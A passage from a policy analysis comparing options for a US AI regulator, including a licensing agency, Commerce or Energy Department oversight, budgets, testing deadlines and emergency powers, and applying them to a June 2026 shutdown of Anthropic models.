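In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any AI bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control it, which should help bills with Democratic sponsors, but Trump could still veto them.

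### A new agency

The State Department's nonproliferation bureau paid for the best-known proposal for a new agency. In 2022 it gave the consultancy Gladstone AI a contract worth about $250,000 to study the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including government officials and employees of leading developers, and published its plan, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024. The plan carried a notice that it didn't represent the government's views, and the government never adopted it.

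Gladstone wanted the government to first set up temporary safeguards using powers it already had, such as export controls on chips. Congress would then create an agency to license the development of the most powerful models, backed by emergency powers and criminal penalties. The agency would sort models partly by how much computing developers used to train them. Developers would need permission to train a model above one level, and training above a higher level would be illegal. Gladstone also wanted officials to urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences.

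This plan is appealing for nonproliferation because a licensing agency could require good security before training begins, when there is no model to steal. A tester who examines Heron a month before launch can only raise concerns about a model that already exists and could be stolen.

The plan also shows how quickly a detailed rule can go out of date. Gladstone suggested, as an example, that the limit on training could sit just above the computing used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Developers passed that level within about a year. If the limit had been law, the agency would have had to either freeze American AI at its 2024 level or raise the limit repeatedly. Meanwhile, distillation and better training methods would have let smaller models under the limit catch up. A new agency could use other measures, but it would still be regulating something that changes every few months.

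OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that they should create an agency to license powerful models, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent oversight body that year before they turned to the Department of Energy. Rasser has since sketched his own design. These supporters have little in common, but a new agency lets each of them avoid giving the job to a department they distrust. Congress could give it no duty to promote AI and no spying role, so in principle it deals with both worries better than the other three. In practice, it would hire many of its experts from the companies it regulates, and some would hope to return to those companies.

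A new agency's main weakness is the time it would take to become useful. Congress can create an agency quickly when it can build on an existing one. It voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was able to open the following January mostly because it inherited the old commission's regulatory staff. AI has no comparable staff to inherit, since CAISI is small and the weapons scientists would probably stay in weapons work. A new agency would therefore start by borrowing people from the Department of Energy and the NSA, as CAISI does now, but without CAISI's existing relationships.

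### One office or a referee

The four answers look like this when compared on the powers they would have and on the two worries about who holds them:

| | Could it stop an American release? | Would an intelligence official lead? | Would it also promote AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Only by using another body's power | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce regulator | Yes, under any of the three bills | No | Yes |
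| Energy Department | Yes, under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill | No | Yes, through its laboratories |
| New agency | Yes, in Gladstone's design | No | Not unless Congress adds that duty |

On day 30 of Heron's imaginary test, the company had only some of the results. If the Force were in charge, Clayton could call the company and ask it to wait, and it would probably agree, though it wouldn't have to. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would already have been inside the company for months, and the commerce secretary could block the release. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, Heron would stay off the market until the Energy Department had finished. Gladstone's agency would have started asking questions before the company trained Heron.

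The worst feature of that day was that no one was responsible for telling the company whether to wait. The last three would all have avoided this, because the body that received the test results, or its boss, could also act on them. This is a strong reason to keep testing together with the power to delay a release. Checking the security of the weights belongs there too, since it means visiting the same few companies and depends on how dangerous the tests show each model to be. If separate agencies did these three jobs, each could reasonably wait for another to move first.

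The other jobs don't need to be in the same agency. An FBI agent looking for a graduate student's virus, a diplomat in Beijing and a Treasury official freezing a smuggler's bank account all need to hear quickly from the regulator, but they don't need to work for it. Moving them into one agency would separate them from the colleagues who help with the rest of their work, and the State Department's mergers suggest that the first year or two would go badly.

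The United States seems to need one regulator for the domestic jobs and another body to settle disputes between the regulator and other departments. The White House is the natural choice to settle disputes because it outranks the departments, but it shouldn't also make the first decision on each model. If a White House group told Heron's developer to wait, and the State Department thought an ally urgently needed the model to protect its banks, State would have to appeal to the people who had just decided. It would work better if the regulator decided first, within a fixed time, and any department that disagreed sent a senior official to argue its case at the White House. The export licensing committees already work roughly like this, although a dispute about a model would have to be settled in a few days rather than 90.

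Commerce looks like the most practical place for that regulator to begin, because it could start work sooner than a new agency could. The law should require the Energy Department to supply weapons experts and the NSA to supply hackers, but neither should lead. This only partly solves the promotion problem. If the regulator favoured the companies that the commerce secretary was trying to help, Congress could later move it, along with the staff it had trained by then, out of the department.

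## Powers, money and safeguards the responsible body needs

For an AI regulator to be able to do its job, Congress would have to decide more than where to put it. The law would also have to set out what the regulator can order, which models it covers, how much it can spend and who can check its decisions. These choices would be much the same whether Congress put the regulator in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

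### Testing and acting

Rasser distinguishes the power to evaluate a model from the power to act on the result, and wants Congress to grant both. The United States has tried using each without the other. CAISI can test a model but can't make its developer change anything, so when a company refuses a request, officials have to use a law written for another purpose. In June 2026 they used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models without publishing a finding, so outsiders couldn't tell what would count as fixing them.

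That same month OpenAI proposed the compromise mentioned in the first section: testing by CAISI would be compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and permission would be automatic if it missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with the testing. If CAISI has enough testers for two models at a time and three companies submit theirs in the same week, the third model can be released untested.

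OpenAI reasonably wanted to avoid giving a single government office a veto. Under its proposal, developers would still have to publish CAISI's findings and their responses, and they could be liable for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this approach is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, since a lawsuit can't undo an epidemic. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

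The Institute for Security and Technology suggests giving a regulator that misses a deadline a limited extension instead of granting permission automatically. Congress could allow one extension of perhaps two weeks and make a senior official explain it in writing. Without a limit, an overworked regulator could hold up a harmless model for months.

### Which models the law covers

Congress could write the threshold into the statute, leave it to the regulator, or let an official decide model by model, as the NSA's director does under the June 2026 executive order.

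A fixed threshold in a statute gives developers certainty but goes out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but the bill would still have needed amending almost immediately. The paper therefore proposes letting a regulator define "frontier model" and update the definition.

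Letting a regulator set the definition has drawbacks. An earlier version of SB 1047 did this, and legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups. Courts may also object if Congress hands an agency a question of great economic importance with little guidance. Nor can a regulator update binding rules quickly, because it normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. CISA's unfinished rule on reporting cyber incidents shows how long that can take.

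Congress should probably name the dangers and set how serious they must be, while the regulator chooses the technical measure and reviews it at least once a year. The regulator should also be able to call in a smaller model for testing, such as one distilled from a rival's, when there is good evidence that it is dangerous. If the threshold is too low, start-ups with harmless products will wait in the same queue as Heron. The rules must also specify how much a developer can change a tested model before it needs another test, which the EU's AI Act has left unclear.

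### Money and staff

CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has had about $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser. The explanatory statement for Congress's 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to" $10 million for the year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the annual budget at about $15 million by including part of a loan from a government technology fund.

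Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. That funding is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or six to nine times CAISI's budget. Rasser's estimate that CAISI gets a tenth of what Britain spends is therefore a little low. The gap may grow, because the British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

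Several American groups have costed a bigger CAISI, including the Institute for Progress, Third Way, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*:

| Budget | Per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10–15 million | About 30 staff |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Basic tests of new models, with little time for industry or allies |
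| White House request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing and more study of Chinese models |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | All of CAISI's tasks under the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan |
| British institute | About $89 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| Third Way | At least $100 million | Support for compulsory vetting, by CAISI or by licensed private firms |
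| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | An enlarged CAISI, after $155–275 million in set-up costs |

The $84 million estimate is the most detailed, but it covers a body that only tests models and gives advice. A regulator would probably cost more because it would also need lawyers to defend its orders in court and staff who could start an emergency review outside working hours. The estimate also assumes that CAISI could use many of its tests for years, which looks optimistic because tests quickly become too easy as models improve.

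The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That comparison is less useful because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger budget.

Staff will be harder to get than computers. The $84 million figure assumes salaries of about $195,000, or $350,000 per person with overheads, and leading AI companies can pay several times as much. Rasser would exempt the new agency from normal federal pay limits and borrow staff from the NSA and the national laboratories. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. Still, Britain's institute has managed to hire people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

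In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to pass a separate spending law to provide the money. But the Commerce Department could give CAISI more money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account, so CAISI's small budget is partly the department's own choice.

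A tester without enough money comes to depend on the companies it tests. Anthropic's June promise of staff and computing power was helpful, but a regulator that can't work without such help will struggle to tell the company its model isn't ready.

### What to publish and how a company can reply

The regulator could safely publish its overall conclusions and what it told the developer to do, but it would need to withhold the test questions, the most dangerous answers and any intelligence sources. Without enough detail, rival developers may release models with the same weakness, but too much detail lets an attacker learn which model to try.

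OpenAI's blueprint would let companies remove anything from their public safety reports that might harm security or reveal trade secrets. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks those categories are broad enough to cover almost anything, and suggests that each company also give the regulator a complete copy in confidence.

A company also needs to see the evidence against it. Anthropic said in June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, and that the company had worked from a report it believed was behind the order. Anthropic could run its own tests because the report came from another company's researchers. If the evidence had been an intercepted message from a foreign spy agency, Anthropic might not have seen any of it.

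Courts already have ways to handle classified evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. An AI law could go further by letting lawyers and engineers with security clearances see the classified evidence on the company's behalf. A judge could read it too, ideally with help from a cleared scientist who works for neither side. If the evidence included nuclear weapons designs, showing it even to the company's cleared lawyers and engineers might reveal too much, and the company would have to rely on the judge.

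### Keeping the office independent

The commerce secretary can dismiss CAISI's director at any time, and the America First Policy Institute warns that future administrations may try to co-opt the centre. Some closeness to political leaders is normal, however. Britain's AI Security Institute has moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, according to its government web page, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

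Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms that end in different years, so that no president could replace them all at once. This may protect them less than it seems, since in June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission four years before the end of a fixed term.

Mandatory written findings are probably a stronger safeguard against quiet pressure, because it is hard to make several scientists sign a conclusion that their own test results contradict. Rasser would require the agency to publish an unclassified version of each finding. Court review would give companies a reason to read it closely.

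Rasser would rather fund the agency through Congress than through fees on developers, so that it doesn't rely on the industry for its income. Congress could still severely underfund it, as it has more or less done with CAISI. Funding the agency for several years at a time would help.

Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to set, because nearly everyone who knows how to test a frontier model has worked for a developer or might want to. The office could bar staff from judging a former employer's models and make them wait before joining a company they had regulated. A longer wait will discourage more good people from applying, so a year might be a fair compromise.

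Private assessors have a more direct conflict of interest, because developers choose and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could do the work instead, since there are only about five leading American developers. This might be quicker than building a new profession.

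Rasser also wants the agency's authority to expire unless Congress renews it after a review by federal auditors. But an approaching expiry date can drive staff away, as it did at Homeland Security's weapons office. It would be safer to make the agency permanent and let only its emergency powers expire. Congress would still have to reconsider the powers that are easiest to abuse, and the agency's scientists wouldn't have to worry about their jobs.

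### The June claim under Rasser's rules

Rasser's agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. It would have to put its findings in writing, and outside experts would check its work. The agency could start a 72-hour emergency review if a threat were credible and acute, then issue a temporary order and give full written reasons within 30 days. The government would have to prove its case, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

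Seventy-two hours sounds too short, because developers test their own models for months. But the agency would be checking one specific claim about a model it had already reviewed. Its response would depend on what it found:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | Repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to attackers | Conditions on release, narrower access, more logging |
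| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, compulsory fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, involvement of other agencies |

Applied to the claim about Fable 5 in June 2026, the process might have gone like this:

| Date | What happened | Under Rasser's process |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Government and private testers attack Fable's safeguards; Anthropic then releases it | A 30-day review ends with a written finding |
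| About 11 June | Amazon's chief executive takes a bypass to the treasury secretary | The treasury secretary sends it to the agency, and the 72 hours begin |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter leads Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide | Testers repeat the bypass and try the same task on other models |
| 14 June | Both models are off | The agency announces its finding and a temporary remedy |
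| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again | An outside evaluator checks Anthropic's repair |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls | The order has probably ended |
| 14 July | The government has published no technical finding | Full written reasons are due |

Whether the testers had agreed with Anthropic or with David Sacks about the bypass, their finding would not have required an 18-day worldwide shutdown of Fable. If they had found, as Anthropic said, that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things, the company would have had to repair and monitor Fable while customers kept using it. If they had found, as Sacks said, that the bypass was dangerous, they might have limited Fable to customers whose identities Anthropic had checked.

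The agency would also have had time to ask who was using the models. The NSA was using the latest version of Mythos and was among those affected by the order, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Checking with the NSA first could have prevented disruption to some of the government's own work.

Written reasons would also have been a clear improvement. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick explained the end of the controls by saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer couldn't tell from that explanation what to fix.

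A 30-day review would probably have missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found within days of Fable's launch. Anthropic says that American and British officials and outside firms helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, yet this testing did not find it. The review would have helped mainly by recording how Fable normally behaved, which would have made the later claim about the bypass quicker to check.

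Rasser's proposal also leaves unclear whether a model would stay online during the 72 hours. If a bypass let anyone attack a power grid, leaving the model online for three days would be reckless. Congress could let the agency pause a model immediately. The pause would end automatically after 72 hours unless the agency had confirmed the threat. Even with such a pause, Fable could have been back online by the Monday.

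### Objections to a stronger regulator

One common objection is that the companies would capture the regulator. Rasser replies that a rival's private report set off the June shutdown. This is a good argument against informal decisions, but it doesn't show that a formal agency would resist pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology worries most about who designs the tests. If CAISI develops its methods with the companies and relies on their measurements, industry could in effect decide what counts as dangerous, even under a neutral law. The regulator should listen to the companies' experts but write the tests itself and have outsiders check them.

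A president could also misuse the agency's powers. Third Way warns that future administrations might control releases for reasons unrelated to safety. Rasser replies that officials can already do this with fewer checks. But a power designed for AI would be harder to challenge. In June, Anthropic could have argued that export law didn't apply, and a new AI law would remove that defence. Congress should therefore grant the power only if it also requires the written findings and court review.

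Critics also fear delay. Third Way notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, citing a sunscreen ingredient approved in the United States in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Rasser thinks a 30-day review would add little time because most of it would overlap with companies' own testing. This is plausible if companies submit nearly finished models early, but much less plausible if the agency has 30 staff.

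Chinese companies could gain from any delay, since they could publish a model while an American rival waited for approval. A 30-day wait matters when open-weight models are only months behind at hacking. Rasser argues that sudden shutdowns do more damage than scheduled reviews, because customers can plan for a review. That seems right for customers such as hospitals and banks. Rasser also expects an American security certificate to help companies sell models abroad, as federal certification helped cloud companies sell to US agencies. This is less certain, because foreign governments don't have to accept the certificate.

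### Building the office before writing the rules

Winter and Bullock would first build the government's ability to regulate and hold off on most restrictions until the need is clear. They point out that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home recording, most of which personal computers soon made obsolete. But hiring experts, setting up secure laboratories and learning to handle companies' secrets take years, so a government that waits for an unmistakable danger will start too late.

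They would therefore begin with measures that cost taxpayers money but barely slow developers down. These include funding CAISI, protecting employees who report serious risks, setting voluntary security standards and requiring companies to report test results. A Biden-era proposal for such reports would have asked roughly five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation, because they think AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Even someone who expects less change could consider $84 million a year cheap.

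One worry is that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that better tests and more experts are hard to abuse, and that Congress can supervise the rest. Because they take the risk of abuse seriously, they leave broader emergency powers out of their plan, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Rasser, by contrast, wants Congress to create an emergency power now.

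Their essay appeared in April 2026, and the events of June favour Rasser on this point. The government lacked a purpose-built power but still took drastic action, using an older law with fewer safeguards. Winter and Bullock's caution makes more sense for the routine 30-day reviews, because making them compulsory while CAISI has 30 staff would produce either a long queue or careless approvals.

Congress could pass one law in which the money, the reporting duties and a narrow emergency power start at once, while compulsory reviews begin only after auditors confirm that the office can finish them on time. The law should also set a deadline for that check and require the commerce secretary to explain any failure to Congress. Otherwise, an administration that disliked the reviews could put them off indefinitely by keeping the office small.
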